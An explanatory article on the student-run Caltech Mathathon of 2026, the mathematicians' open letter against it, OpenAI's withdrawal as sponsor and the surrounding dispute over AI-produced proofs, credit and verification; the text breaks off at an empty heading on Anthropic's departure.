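# OpenAI's withdrawal from the Caltech Mathathon in September 2026

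## What happened, and the background a reader needs

The Mathathon is a student-run mathematics contest at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). Caltech students, mostly undergraduates, planned the original version in August 2026. A hundred teams would get 40 hours to work on unsolved mathematics problems with large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Both companies promised the computing credits. In September Tasmin Chu, a Caltech graduate student, drafted an open letter asking the organisers to suspend the event, and hundreds of mathematicians signed it. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship on September 10, and Anthropic and the organisers parted ways soon afterwards. On September 28 the organisers and some of their critics jointly announced a redesigned contest, in which teams would look for new proofs of known results.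 Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, recounted these events in its October 22 instalment.

The main dates are these:

- August: the students secure AI credits from both companies and put up a website, which gives October 9–11 as the date of the contest (by September the start date is October 30).
- September 8: OpenAI announces that its AI agents have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the motion of fluids, and a dispute over credit breaks out.
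- September 9: the open letter appears, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI退出数学活动赞助，此前被批抢功制造“垃圾数学”* (2026).
- September 10: Dan Roberts, a research lead at OpenAI, posts news of the withdrawal, as McKay (2026), in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'*, reported, and the organisers publish a reply to the letter.
- September 11: 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, publish a declaration on AI companies and mathematics, which one of them introduces on his blog (Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*).
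- September 21: a group of mathematicians hosted at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton announces itself as the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026).
- September 28: the organisers and their critics publish the joint statement.
- October 6: OpenAI posts 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems and withdraws three of them within a day because of errors, a sequence that Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) records.
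- October 15: the Simons Foundation, a funder of basic science, announces a joint effort with OpenAI and Anthropic, worth 15 million dollars, to pay mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research (EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026)).
- Mid-November: the organisers' planned date for the redesigned contest.

### Proofs, and credit for them

A proof is an argument that starts from agreed assumptions and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow from earlier ones. The conclusion of a correct proof is a theorem, and no later experiment can overturn it. An open problem is a question that nobody has answered yet. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe, often for good reasons, but have not proved. In May 2026, a conjecture that most specialists had trusted for decades turned out to be false.

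A mathematician who has a proof normally writes it up and posts it online as a preprint, a paper that no journal has vetted. Most preprints go on arXiv, a free public server. The author also sends the paper to a journal for peer review, in which the editor asks one or more specialists to look for mistakes and judge whether the paper deserves publication. These referees are usually unpaid, and a long technical proof can take them months or even years to check. They sometimes miss mistakes because they seldom reconstruct every line.

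Formal proofs are a way around that last difficulty. An ordinary proof skips many steps that an expert reader can fill in. In a formal proof, the author writes out every step in a language that a computer can read, and a program called a proof assistant checks each one. Lean is a popular language for this. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician's essay in Scientific American, explains that proof assistants do not themselves use AI, and that researchers use them to be more certain of their own and other people's work. A human still has to confirm that the statement in the Lean file is the one mathematicians wanted to prove.

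Mathematicians give most of the credit for a result to whoever proves it first. Jobs, prizes and reputations depend on that credit, so a young researcher can lose years of work by being scooped (losing the race to publish when others are known to be close). Custom makes the competition a little less harsh. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* says mathematicians take care not to scoop each other "at the last mile". It also says they owe the field talks, explanations and the training of students, in addition to the theorem itself. Authors must also cite the earlier work that influenced them.

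Grant Sanderson, who makes the mathematics videos of the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, argues in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that solving problems has always been a proxy that the profession could count and reward in place of its real aim, human understanding. The proxy worked because for most of history it was hard to produce a proof without understanding something. He suggests giving good new explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have received.

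### Three results from the summer of 2026

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set ten research problems for AI systems to solve in a week. Scientific American's report, *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, concluded that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. By the end of August that judgement looked out of date, and the Mathathon's organisers listed three results on the contest's original website, Caltech Mathathon (2026), as evidence of "groundbreaking progress in pure math".

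The earliest of them concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If $n$ points are placed on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart? A row of points spaced one unit apart gives $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$. Erdős did better by choosing the scale of the grid carefully. Some whole numbers are sums of two squares in several ways (65 is both 1 + 64 and 16 + 49), and if $m$ is a number with very many such sums, then a large grid contains many pairs of points at distance $\sqrt{m}$. Shrinking the grid by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$ makes all those distances 1. This gives $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. Since $\log\log n$ grows without limit, though very slowly, the exponent tends to 1 as $n$ grows. Erdős conjectured that this is true even for the best possible arrangements, and he eventually offered 500 dollars for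 a proof or a disproof.

On May 20 OpenAI (2026) announced a disproof by one of its internal models, which was built for general reasoning rather than specifically for mathematics. The model showed that, for infinitely many $n$, some arrangements of $n$ points have at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number.

Erdős's grid is a number system, the Gaussian integers, which are the numbers $a+bi$ with $a$ and $b$ whole. Erdős used larger and larger grids within this one system. The model's construction instead bounds the size of the numbers and uses an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems. Each system forms a regular lattice in a space of many dimensions, where a point's coordinates are a long list of complex numbers. The construction needs systems with very many elements whose coordinates all have length exactly 1. Adding one of these elements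 to a lattice point gives another lattice point. Keeping only one coordinate of each point projects the lattice onto the plane, where each of those additions becomes a step of length exactly 1. If the number of such elements grows fast enough with the dimension, the number of unit distances grows faster than the number of points by a fixed power. Number theorists had known for decades how to build suitable sequences of number systems, but nobody had made them work on this problem.

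The result stands, and nine mathematicians published a shorter, human-verified proof, along with their individual reactions, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). Their version gives an exponent of only about $1 + 6\times10^{-38}$, but one of the nine, Will Sawin, found a refinement that raises it to 1.014. Another, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, he would have recommended acceptance without hesitation. Later papers on the subject include *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) in July and *On ill-distributed $B_3$ and $B_4$ sets* (2026) in November, whose main proof came out of repeated exchanges with a newer OpenAI model. Erdős's original question, how many unit distances there can be at most,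 was still open in May, when the best known upper bound was $n^{4/3}$, from 1984.

The August 1 result concerns sofic groups. A group is a collection of reversible operations that can be performed one after another, like the turns of a Rubik's cube. Infinite groups are hard to study directly, so mathematicians try to approximate them with shuffles of finitely many objects. A group is sofic if, for any finite set of its elements and any margin of error, each element can be matched with a shuffle of some finite collection of objects. The shuffles must combine as the elements do, except on a small fraction of the objects, and different elements must get shuffles that differ almost everywhere. The whole numbers under addition are a simple example. They can be approximated by a clock with a million hours, on which 3 plus 5 is still 8 and addition fails only for numbers big enough to wrap around.

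For 27 years nobody could prove that every group is sofic or give an explicit example of one that isn't. The question mattered because several general conjectures about groups had already been proved for sofic groups, so a proof that all groups are sofic would have proved those conjectures for every group. The organisers listed the first explicit non-sofic group, which shows that not every group is sofic, and cited a Lean file in a public collection of OpenAI's proofs. So the proof is a formal one, checked by a computer rather than by referees.

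The third item, dated August 23, is about the six-sphere. The surface of an ordinary ball is a two-dimensional sphere. The six-sphere is its analogue in seven-dimensional space, the set of all points at distance 1 from a centre. A complex structure on it would be a kind of atlas, a set of overlapping maps that label each point with three complex numbers, where the conversion from one map to the next obeys the strict rules of calculus with complex numbers. The ordinary sphere has an atlas of this kind. Work from the early 1950s ruled one out for every sphere except these two, leaving only the six-sphere undecided. Mathematicians knew that the six-sphere has a weaker structure, a consistent way to multiply directions by $i$ at each point. The standard version of that structure does not come from any atlas, and the open question was whether some other version does.

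The organisers listed the answer as yes, "open 78 years; unverified", and linked to a paper on the website of Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. It is unclear whether the paper has since been verified. Earlier announcements of both a yes and a no had failed to convince specialists, so the organisers' caution was sensible. It seems best to treat the question as unsettled, and the argument over the Mathathon depends little on the answer.

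### Unease before September

None of the nine mathematicians who wrote about the unit-distance proof doubted that it was correct, and several were thrilled. But in the same paper, two of them raised worries that were voiced again, much more angrily, in September.

Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out that the public sees the successes and not the many times an AI model has produced a wrong proof with equal confidence. She expected that it would often be easier for AI to convince people it had a proof than to find a correct one, and thought mathematicians were badly prepared for that. She also noticed that the model's paper did not properly cite earlier work on closely related ideas. Readers would assume that a human author didn't know about that work and had discovered the ideas independently. It is hard to assume the same of a model that is, as Wood put it, in some sense "familiar" with all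 of it.

Victor Wang asked about what he called the implicit social contract between mathematicians and AI companies. The proof relied on ideas that Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had published freely, and Wang asked whether they had expected that a company's model might use their papers to produce headlines with money at stake. He also said that checking had gone smoothly because the whole argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to spend time checking a longer one.

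OpenAI had handled the May announcement with some care compared with what followed. Outside mathematicians had checked the proof beforehand, and their companion paper came out the same day. Even so, The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026), published in mid-June, described a field on the defensive after a "head-spinning month". Also in June, a working group of mathematicians issued the Leiden Declaration, a set of recommendations on AI in mathematics, according to 澎湃新闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*.

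Announcements of AI results became more frequent over the summer. In the open letter Chu drafted, the signatories wrote that new results were appearing on social media every week, often poorly explained, while people working on the same problems learned they were too late. They saw companies racing each other to be first to solve famous conjectures. The students' website went up during this period, with a list of three trophies and a question about "the role of a mathematician when AI can solve conjectures faster".

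## How students planned and funded the Mathathon

Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old second-year student at Caltech, had the idea for the Mathathon in August. Brian Zhao, a fellow student, recalled in Quanta Magazine that Moreno-Earle wondered what would happen if they took some AI, locked themselves "in a basement for 40 hours" and tried to solve some open problems. The two of them and a few others then asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits. They weren't entirely serious and expected the company to offer about $50,000, but Anthropic agreed to the full amount. OpenAI promised the same amount shortly afterwards, and several start-ups and other technology companies also offered support.

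The size of the gifts probably helped a lot to expand the event from a few friends in a basement to an international contest. The students eventually planned for a hundred teams, each with $20,000 in credits. The $50,000 they had expected would have supplied only two teams.

The students left themselves little time to organise the Mathathon. The newest result on its home page on September 1 dates from August 23, so they must have finished that version in the last days of August. The contest was to start on October 9, which gave them about six weeks to choose the teams, recruit mathematicians as judges and find space on campus for everyone. When the criticism came, they wrote that they had never run an event on this scale, 凤凰网 reported.

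### The original format

The organisers called the Mathathon a hackathon and believed it would be the first for research-level mathematics. A hackathon is usually a weekend event where small teams of programmers build software from scratch, often with a sponsor's tools, and show it to judges at the end. The organisers kept the usual features, including the fixed hours, the sponsors' products and the prizes on the last day. But hackathons work because a half-finished program can still be worth showing, whereas a proof with one bad step may prove nothing.

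Teams applied through a form on the website. The organisers wanted "the top math talent worldwide", but their home page listed no team size or entry requirements, and they didn't explain how they would choose among the applicants. Zhao said in October that 2,000 people had applied to take part or to judge, though that figure may include people who applied after the redesign. Accounts differ on who would compete. McKay wrote of teams of mathematicians, while the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* is mostly about undergraduates, who the signatories feared would lack the expertise to check the models' output.

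The 40 hours would take up most of a weekend (from six on Friday evening, say, until ten on Sunday morning). LAist's *Caltech students organized a ‘Mathathon’ sponsored by Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes a two-day competition. Each team would use frontier models (the most capable AI models available) to work on an unsolved problem. The organisers also invited teams to "build new mathematical theories". That is a much stranger request for a weekend, because a theory is a body of definitions and results, and mathematicians usually need years to find out whether it is useful.

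The home page had no list of problems, so the teams were apparently free to pick their own. There is a good argument for this, since a student who knows a small area well can choose a question in it and has some chance of noticing when a model's idea is good or nonsense. The drawback is that nobody outside the contest would know beforehand which problems the hundred teams would work on, so a mathematician who had spent two years on one of them would get no warning.

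After the 40 hours, each team would defend its result before leading mathematicians, much as a doctoral student defends a thesis. The organisers wrote that these mathematicians would assess how well the team understood the result. This was their main safeguard against a team copying out a model's proof. It was a reasonable one, because people who can answer questions about every step of an argument have at least read it closely and may well have caught some of its mistakes.

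Defences would have been hard to do properly for a hundred teams, though. At half an hour per team, they would have taken 50 hours, so the organisers would have needed ten panels sitting at once to finish in five hours. A panel can find out in half an hour whether students understand their proof, but it can seldom check whether a long proof is right in that time.

The organisers seem to have known this, because they split the prizes into two rounds. They would award the first at the event, for the "most promising and well-explained results", and the second after the mathematical community had time to verify the results. They didn't write on the home page who would do this, or offer to pay for it.

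A different account of the second round had appeared by September 11. 凤凰网, summarising a Business Insider report, said that teams with promising and clearly explained answers would advance and receive six more months and additional credits to continue their research. The organisers may have changed the plan, or they may always have intended to offer both the extra time and the later prizes. The extra time matters because it would let the teams find their own mistakes and write a readable paper, whereas a prize for verified results leaves the checking to other people.

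The open letter argued that forty hours is too short to understand, solve and communicate a problem, and it did not mention the six-month second round. That round would have answered much of the objection for the teams that advanced, but the other teams would have had only until Sunday.

### What teams had to publish

According to the critics' open letter, the rules did not require participants to post their results on arXiv after the event. This is consistent with the home page, where the organisers did not mention preprints, journal submissions or formal proofs. They also did not mention citing earlier work, contacting researchers already working on a problem, or recording what the model and the team had each done. They did not say there whether a sponsor could announce a team's result as an achievement of its model.

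Not requiring teams to publish their proofs was a real flaw. If a team claims to have proved a conjecture but doesn't release a written proof, other mathematicians can't check the claim or safely ignore it. This would be especially awkward for someone working on the same conjecture.

Requiring every team to post a preprint straight after the contest would have created another problem, because mathematicians would have faced up to a hundred hasty papers in the same week, which is close to what the signatories feared. A rule that teams must publish at the end of the second round, and make no public claims before then, might have avoided both problems.

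### Two million dollars in credits

On September 1 the heading of the home page promised "$1M+ AI credits". Anthropic's $1 million came to $10,000 for each of the hundred teams, and OpenAI's matching $1 million added another $10,000 per team. The total was $20,000 per team and $2 million overall, matching the figures in the open letter. That is $500 per team for each hour of the contest.

Giving a hundred teams $20,000 each would have used up the whole $2 million in the first round, yet the teams that advanced were supposed to get more. The organisers would have had to find a further gift or collect what other teams had not spent.

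AI companies sell access to their models in two main ways. Most people use an app, either free or for a monthly fee. Programmers and businesses more often pay by usage through an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send requests to the model. The company charges for each token, a word or piece of a word, that the model receives or produces. Credits are a prepaid balance from which the company deducts these charges. Students at the University of Pennsylvania, for example, used prepaid API credits to run OpenAI's coding agent for a project on homelessness (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2026).

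With $20,000 to spend in a weekend, a team can run many copies of a model at once, some trying different approaches to the problem and others checking that work for errors. If a model cost $20 per million tokens, a round number used for illustration, $20,000 would buy a billion tokens, or roughly 750 million English words. A person reading 250 words a minute for all 40 hours, without sleeping, would get through 600,000 words, less than a thousandth of the total. Some of the budget would pay for text that the models read rather than wrote, but they would still write far more than a person could read. A team that used its whole budget would have to rely on the models to choose which attempts a human should review.

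For the students, $2 million in credits was worth much less than $2 million in cash, unless they would have bought that much computing anyway. A team can't spend credits on flights, meals or a judge's time, or use Anthropic's credits to run OpenAI's models, and the organisers could not turn them into prize money.

Credits probably cost the companies less too. A credit's dollar value is what a customer would pay, but the company pays only to run the model. That costs less than the price if the company makes a profit on each request, and close to nothing if nobody uses the credit. In return, a hundred teams of talented young people would spend a weekend learning to use its product. This may help explain why Anthropic agreed so readily to a sum the students had named half-jokingly, although the company's reasons are not known.

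### The other sponsors

The September 1 home page listed ten supporters, without giving amounts. Anthropic was first, followed by expMath (Exponentiating Mathematics), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA set it up to speed up progress in pure mathematics, especially by developing AI that could work as a mathematician's co-author. The supporters therefore included a public funder that shared the companies' interest in AI for mathematics. The open letter's signatories objected at length to corporate influence but did not mention DARPA.

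The other eight were private firms. They included 8VC, a venture capital firm, and Cognition, which makes an AI system for writing software. The rest were Conway, Oratomic, dmodel, Normal, Extraordinary and Conjectures.io. It is unclear which of the ten, if any, had promised money for things that credits can't buy.

OpenAI was not on the list, even though, according to Quanta, it had made its pledge before the website went up. The company may have agreed informally in August and settled the details later, or the students may have been slow to update the page. The "$1M+" in the heading also suggests that they were not yet publicly counting OpenAI's $1 million. By the time the open letter appeared on September 9, its signatories could name both companies and the full $2 million.

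### Three sets of dates

By then the contest's date had also changed from Friday, October 9, to Friday, October 30, so the 40 hours would have ended on Sunday, November 1.

The reason for the three-week delay is unclear. It can't have been the letter, which already gave the later date. It might have been private criticism, as the signatories wrote that people at Caltech and elsewhere had taken their concerns directly to the organisers, and that some had suggested ways of restructuring the event. But students trying to arrange a contest for a hundred teams in six weeks could easily have needed more time anyway.

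The move to mid-November came with the redesign. By then the organisers had changed the task and lost both AI sponsors, and a nonprofit and a trading firm had stepped in with funding and practical help. Any of these changes could explain the further two-week delay, but this is also a guess.

### What the organisers wanted to find out

According to Quanta, the students thought AI could shorten the time needed to come up with and develop a new mathematical idea, and they wanted contestants to try it. On the application page, as quoted by McKay, they also gave teams a broader question to answer: "How can we responsibly use AI tools to augment human understanding of mathematics?" 凤凰网 adds that they presented the event as a place for young mathematicians to practise using AI in this way.

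On the home page, by contrast, the organisers told visitors in the heading to "solve an open problem". Below the three results from the summer, they asked two questions, including "How much can AI speed up the process from ideation to peer-reviewed publication?"

The Mathathon could have answered only a small part of this. A team might get from an idea to a draft in 40 hours, but the organisers would have had to follow the results through peer review, long after the event ended. They would also have needed a comparison group, such as similar students working on similar problems without AI. Neither appears on the home page. A hundred teams could still have produced useful examples of where the models helped and where they wasted people's time, especially if the organisers had collected failures as well as successes.

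The other question was what role mathematicians would have once AI can solve conjectures faster. A contest is better suited to this question, since the organisers could watch what contestants did while the models worked on proofs. Some might spend the weekend choosing and rephrasing problems, and others looking for mistakes. The defence would then show whether contestants also understood the result.

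The signatories of the open letter quoted this question as an example of damaging misinformation. They read it as a claim that AI already solves conjectures faster than people do, and called that claim "both motivated and empirically dubious". A mathematician who came across the page in early September had good reason to read it this way, because the students had introduced both questions as ones that recent progress in AI "raises", directly under the list of the summer's three results. The students could still have meant the question as a hypothetical about a time when AI will be faster.

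## The open letter, its signatories and the organisers' reply

Tasmin Chu, a PhD student at Caltech, drafted the open letter and signed it first. Seven of the next nine signatories were also Caltech PhD students, so the protest began among graduate students on the organisers' own campus.

The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* lists its first 35 signatories in the order they signed. They worked in seven countries. Seventeen were professors or led research groups, eleven were PhD students, and most of the rest were postdocs. Antoine Song, a professor at Caltech, signed twelfth. The best known of the 35 is Peter Scholze, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn, who won the Fields Medal in 2018 and signed 34th. Scholze is not against computers in mathematics; in 2020 he challenged users of Lean to check a difficult theorem of his own, and they finished in 2022.

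Many of the early signatories from outside Caltech study infinite groups or a closely related subject. Henry Wilton, for example, is a professor of topology and group theory at Cambridge. Some of them may have signed because the August 1 AI result on sofic groups was in their field, or colleagues in this fairly small field may have forwarded the letter to each other.

### Who could sign, and how many did

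Anyone in the Caltech community could sign the letter, including undergraduates and members of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages for NASA. Outside Caltech, only research mathematicians at PhD-student level or above could sign.

Headlines about "771 mathematicians" are therefore inexact. The number of non-mathematicians is hard to determine because the Caltech PhD students near the top of the list gave their university but not their department. Non-mathematicians were probably a small minority, since 26 of the first 35 people signed from outside Caltech and so had to be research mathematicians.

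Nine of the first 35 signatories were at Caltech, and Ila Varma of the University of Toronto mentioned having studied there. The other 25 gave no connection to Caltech. Some early news reports made the group sound narrower than this. McKay and 凤凰网 both attributed the letter to current and former Caltech mathematicians, which may fairly describe the people who started it.

Proofs and Prompts, a blog on mathematics and AI, received the letter on September 8 and posted it on September 10, with 771 names. 凤凰网, following Business Insider, dates the letter's publication to September 9. Both dates can be right, because the letter also circulated as a shared online document that people could read before the blog posted it.

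OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result the same day, September 8. The letter does not mention the result, and Chu had evidently written most or all of the text before the quarrel over the result began. But people who signed on September 9 or 10 almost certainly knew about the quarrel, and it probably prompted a good number of people to sign.

In October Quanta Magazine reported that the letter had quickly attracted "several thousand" signatures, but in the same article Brian Zhao, one of the Mathathon's organisers, said that two thousand mathematicians had signed. Zhao's figure seems safer because it is more specific and an organiser had little reason to exaggerate the opposition. It was a round number, though, and he was comparing it with an equally round number of applicants.

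The letter is separate from the Fields medallists' declaration, which came out on September 11. The declaration had over 7,000 signatures by September 18, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Those signatures were not for suspending the Mathathon.

### The charge against the companies

The first half of the letter is mostly about AI companies. The signatories argue that the companies see research mathematics as a chance to advertise, so they race each other to prove famous conjectures and announce results without the talks, mentoring or consideration for rival researchers that mathematicians expect of one another. The signatories say that mathematicians then have to check the results, explain them to everyone else and sometimes show that they are wrong, all without pay or credit, and that the race also bypasses peer review.

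The signatories concluded from this that AI companies were committing research misconduct. They linked the phrase to a Scientific American article in which experts had said the same about OpenAI's recent results. US federal policy limits the term to fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, but the signatories used it more broadly.

Outsiders can check the letter's premises about what the companies did, such as whether a company published a readable paper or contacted researchers who were close to the same result. The claims about motive are much harder to establish. The signatories wrote that the companies' intent was "clearly to extract the prestige" of new results, but their evidence was the same conduct, which haste or inexperience could also explain.

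The letter gives no examples of a badly explained result, a researcher whose career had suffered or a mathematician who had spent weeks on unpaid checking. This kept it short and probably made it easier to sign, since nobody had to agree about a particular case. It also let the signatories treat all the companies and all their announcements alike. OpenAI's unit-distance proof in May fits the letter's description poorly, because outside mathematicians had checked it beforehand.

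### Five concerns about the contest

The signatories then argued that the Mathathon would make all this worse. They listed five concerns:

1. Undergraduates might be unable to check what the models produced, and the rules did not require them to post it on arXiv. The contest would produce "slop mathematics" for others to verify and add to the companies' race.
2. It would give AI companies more financial and social leverage over mathematics, and participants were unlikely to learn to think critically about the companies or their tools.
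3. Forty hours is too short to understand a problem deeply, solve it and explain the solution.
4. The question on the contest's website about AI solving conjectures faster would spread misinformation about research.
5. Mathematicians have not agreed on how to judge AI-generated results or deal with AI companies, so taking part in an event so closely tied to two of them could damage a young person's reputation.

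They also complained that the companies would take credit for the students' work, that researchers who were proving the same results might have to drop their projects, and that there was no reasonable future in which every mathematician would get $20,000 in AI credits to prove a result.

The letter uses "slop mathematics" only in its list, as a name for the work students would produce in the contest. 凤凰网's headline instead says critics accused OpenAI of producing it. The misreading is understandable, because the signatories wrote that checking would "again" fall to the mathematical community, which suggests they had a similar view of the companies' own results.

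The objections to the students' own rules don't depend on the charge against the companies. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had behaved perfectly all summer, a hundred teams would still have come out of the weekend with proofs that many of them couldn't properly check, and nobody would have been responsible for checking them afterwards. Forty hours would have been just as short, and a team could still have scooped a doctoral student by accident, whoever had paid for the computing.

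The worry about slop is in some tension with the worry about scooping, because a proof has to be correct to beat anyone to the result, and "slop" is a harsh name for a correct proof. But announcing a proof that nobody has checked can do harm whether it is right or wrong. A doctoral student working on the same problem may have to wait months to find out which it is, without knowing whether to carry on with their own proof.

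The objection to corporate influence relies more on the general charge. The signatories wrote only that the companies' goals are "not necessarily aligned" with those of science, which is true of almost any sponsor. That is a reason to stop a student contest only if there are grounds to expect these sponsors to misuse it. One such ground is the prediction that they would take credit for the students' work, which is based mainly on the companies' past behaviour. The organisers could have addressed much of this by asking both sponsors for written terms on who could announce a result and how.

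The warning about young people's reputations is partly circular. If taking part in the Mathathon harmed a student's career, it would be because other mathematicians disapproved, and the letter's signatories were the most likely to disapprove. They could have reduced the danger by promising not to hold participation against anyone. Still, the warning may well have been accurate, and a second-year student would have wanted to hear it before applying.

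The complaint about money seems the weakest. The $20,000 was for a whole team at the companies' list prices, so it is a poor guide to what each mathematician would need. Many experimental scientists need equipment that costs far more. The contest would also have given expensive tools to students who could not have bought them. The signatories had a better point if they meant that mathematics has been unusually cheap to do, and that people at poorer universities will lose out if that changes. That is a good reason to worry about the field's future, but cancelling one contest would do little to help.

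The case against the original format is still fairly strong even if one rejects every accusation in the first half of the letter. Most of it supports changing the rules rather than cancelling the event. The organisers could have required teams to write up their proofs, given them more time, published the problems in advance and recruited people to check the results.

### The demand to suspend

The signatories made their most serious accusation against AI companies, but did not ask OpenAI or Anthropic to withdraw or to change how they announce results. They made demands only of the student organisers, asking them to suspend the event and, three sentences later, to "give up this harmful enterprise entirely". These are different requests, since the organisers could bring back a suspended event once they had fixed its problems.

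The signatories justified the harsher request by saying that some of them had privately offered the organisers ways to restructure the Mathathon. They described the result as unsatisfactory and the organisers' responses as "inadequate and unacceptable". This matters because, if the rules could have been fixed, the organisers' refusal to fix them was the best reason for cancelling.

It is unclear how much the organisers had refused. The signatories did not describe their proposals or the answers they got, and "inadequate" could mean an outright refusal or an offer to change less than the critics wanted. The organisers may also have felt unable to agree to some changes so soon after accepting $2 million in credits for a contest on open problems.

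The organisers proved willing to change a great deal soon afterwards. According to Quanta, they and the signatories were already beginning to talk when OpenAI withdrew on September 10. Mayla Ward, a Caltech graduate student who had signed the letter, came up with the idea for the new format. The organisers may have been more flexible all along than the signatories believed, or they may have changed their minds because hundreds of people signed. The timing favours the second explanation, since the talks started within about a day of the letter's publication, but both can be partly true.

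### The organisers' reply

The organisers replied on September 10 in "A response from Mathathon", which Proofs and Prompts posted the same day as the letter. The notes to *How a Student-Led AI Math Contest Became a Lightning Rod*, a Learning Curve podcast episode about the dispute, list both texts.

According to 凤凰网, the organisers wrote that they had not meant to cause so much controversy. They argued that events like the Mathathon encourage young people to stay passionate about mathematics, use modern tools to interest them, and help them stay hopeful at a confusing time. They also said this was their first event on such a scale and thanked people for the feedback.

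These remarks are the most direct reply to the concern about young mathematicians. The signatories had written that the event "exploits" people at the start of their careers, while the organisers described it as a source of encouragement. Both descriptions could be right, since a student might enjoy the weekend, learn a lot and leave more hopeful about mathematics even if a sponsor used the student's proof in an advertisement. The 2,000 applications that Zhao later counted suggest that many people wanted what the organisers were offering, but they don't show who would have got the credit.

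The remarks also defend the students' intentions, which the signatories had hardly attacked. They objected to the contest's likely effects, and well-meaning organisers can still leave strangers with a hundred proofs to check. The admission of inexperience is more useful, because it makes it plausible that the gaps in the rules were oversights.

The organisers' best answers to the other four concerns were in their plan for the contest. The defences promised on the Caltech Mathathon home page partly address the worry about slop, and the six-month second round eases the complaint about forty hours. To answer the concern about misinformation, the organisers could have pointed to the milder question on their application page or reworded the one on the home page.

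The plan did much less to address corporate influence. The organisers thanked critics for their feedback but did not settle whether OpenAI or Anthropic could advertise a team's proof as its own model's achievement, or what would happen to a researcher already working on the same problem. They also did not resolve the dispute over the private proposals, which the signatories had cited as grounds for demanding that the students give up the event.

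## OpenAI's withdrawal and its later dealings with mathematicians

OpenAI's Dan Roberts announced the withdrawal on X on Thursday, September 10. McKay quotes the opening of the post, in which Roberts called the rapid progress of AI in mathematics "disruptive". He wrote that OpenAI wanted to engage more with mathematicians on how to integrate the technology and communicate its effects. He presented the decision as a response to concerns from members of the mathematics community.

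In the passage McKay quotes, Roberts doesn't name the open letter or say which concerns he has in mind. He also doesn't respond to the accusation of research misconduct or to the prediction that AI companies would take credit for the students' work. Business Insider, whose report other outlets drew on, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for comment, but neither replied. Roberts's short post is therefore the main evidence of what OpenAI was thinking.

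### OpenAI's reasons

Criticism from mathematicians almost certainly led OpenAI to withdraw. Roberts said so in a post about a day after the letter came out. It is less clear whether the critics persuaded the company or only embarrassed it.

The timing is some evidence that OpenAI withdrew out of embarrassment. It had announced its Navier–Stokes result two days earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes how questions about other mathematicians' unpublished research immediately clouded the news. OpenAI was therefore already in a much larger quarrel with mathematicians when the letter appeared, and giving up a student contest was an easy way to avoid a second quarrel. But the timing also fits Roberts's explanation, since a company can take mathematicians' concerns seriously partly because it is getting bad press.

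The contest may also have become less useful to OpenAI as publicity. The company began training a new internal model on August 28, when the students were putting up their website, according to its September 21 statement, *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. That model produced the Navier–Stokes proof and, by the date of the statement, had also solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. A few proofs from students using a weaker, public model would have added little to that. This is a guess about motive, and OpenAI may not have considered the contest's publicity value.

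### Whether OpenAI conceded the letter's case

OpenAI could withdraw without accepting any of the letter's main claims. It might have thought the critics were wrong and still decided that a small sponsorship wasn't worth the argument, or that its name on the website would make life harder for the students. Roberts's post suggests at most that mathematicians had raised concerns serious enough to act on.

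McKay noticed that OpenAI had responded to the letter's word "destructive" with "disruptive". The signatories had accused AI companies of behaving badly, whereas a new technology can disrupt a field even if everyone involved behaves well. In the lines McKay quotes, Roberts acknowledged the disruption but did not mention the company's conduct.

The signatories had not asked OpenAI to withdraw. They objected mainly to how the companies announce mathematical results. If OpenAI had promised on September 10 to change its announcements, it would have conceded much more than it did by leaving.

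The withdrawal also did not affect most of the letter's concerns about the contest, such as the forty-hour limit. It reduced OpenAI's influence over the event, but it left Anthropic as the only large AI company giving credits, so any success would have been a success for Claude. With two rival sponsors, either would have found it harder to present the contest as its own.

### What the students lost

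The withdrawal cut each team's credits from $20,000 to $10,000. On the evening of September 11, McKay still wrote that teams would get $20,000 and that the event would start on October 30, so the organisers had apparently not yet publicly changed their plans.

Losing access to a second company's models may have mattered more than losing half the credits, since the remaining half would still have bought more text than a team could read. With both sets of credits, a team could have used one company's model to look for mistakes in a proof by the other's. This would not replace a human check, but models from different companies are somewhat less likely to miss the same mistake than two copies of one model.

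OpenAI also left at an odd moment for a company that wanted more contact with mathematicians. According to Quanta Magazine, it dropped out "abruptly" just as the organisers and some of the letter's signatories were starting to discuss a different format. It could have offered to let the students announce their own results, or to pay for checking them. But the organisers and signatories may have found it easier to agree without OpenAI, given how angry many mathematicians were with it that week.

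### Anthropic's departure

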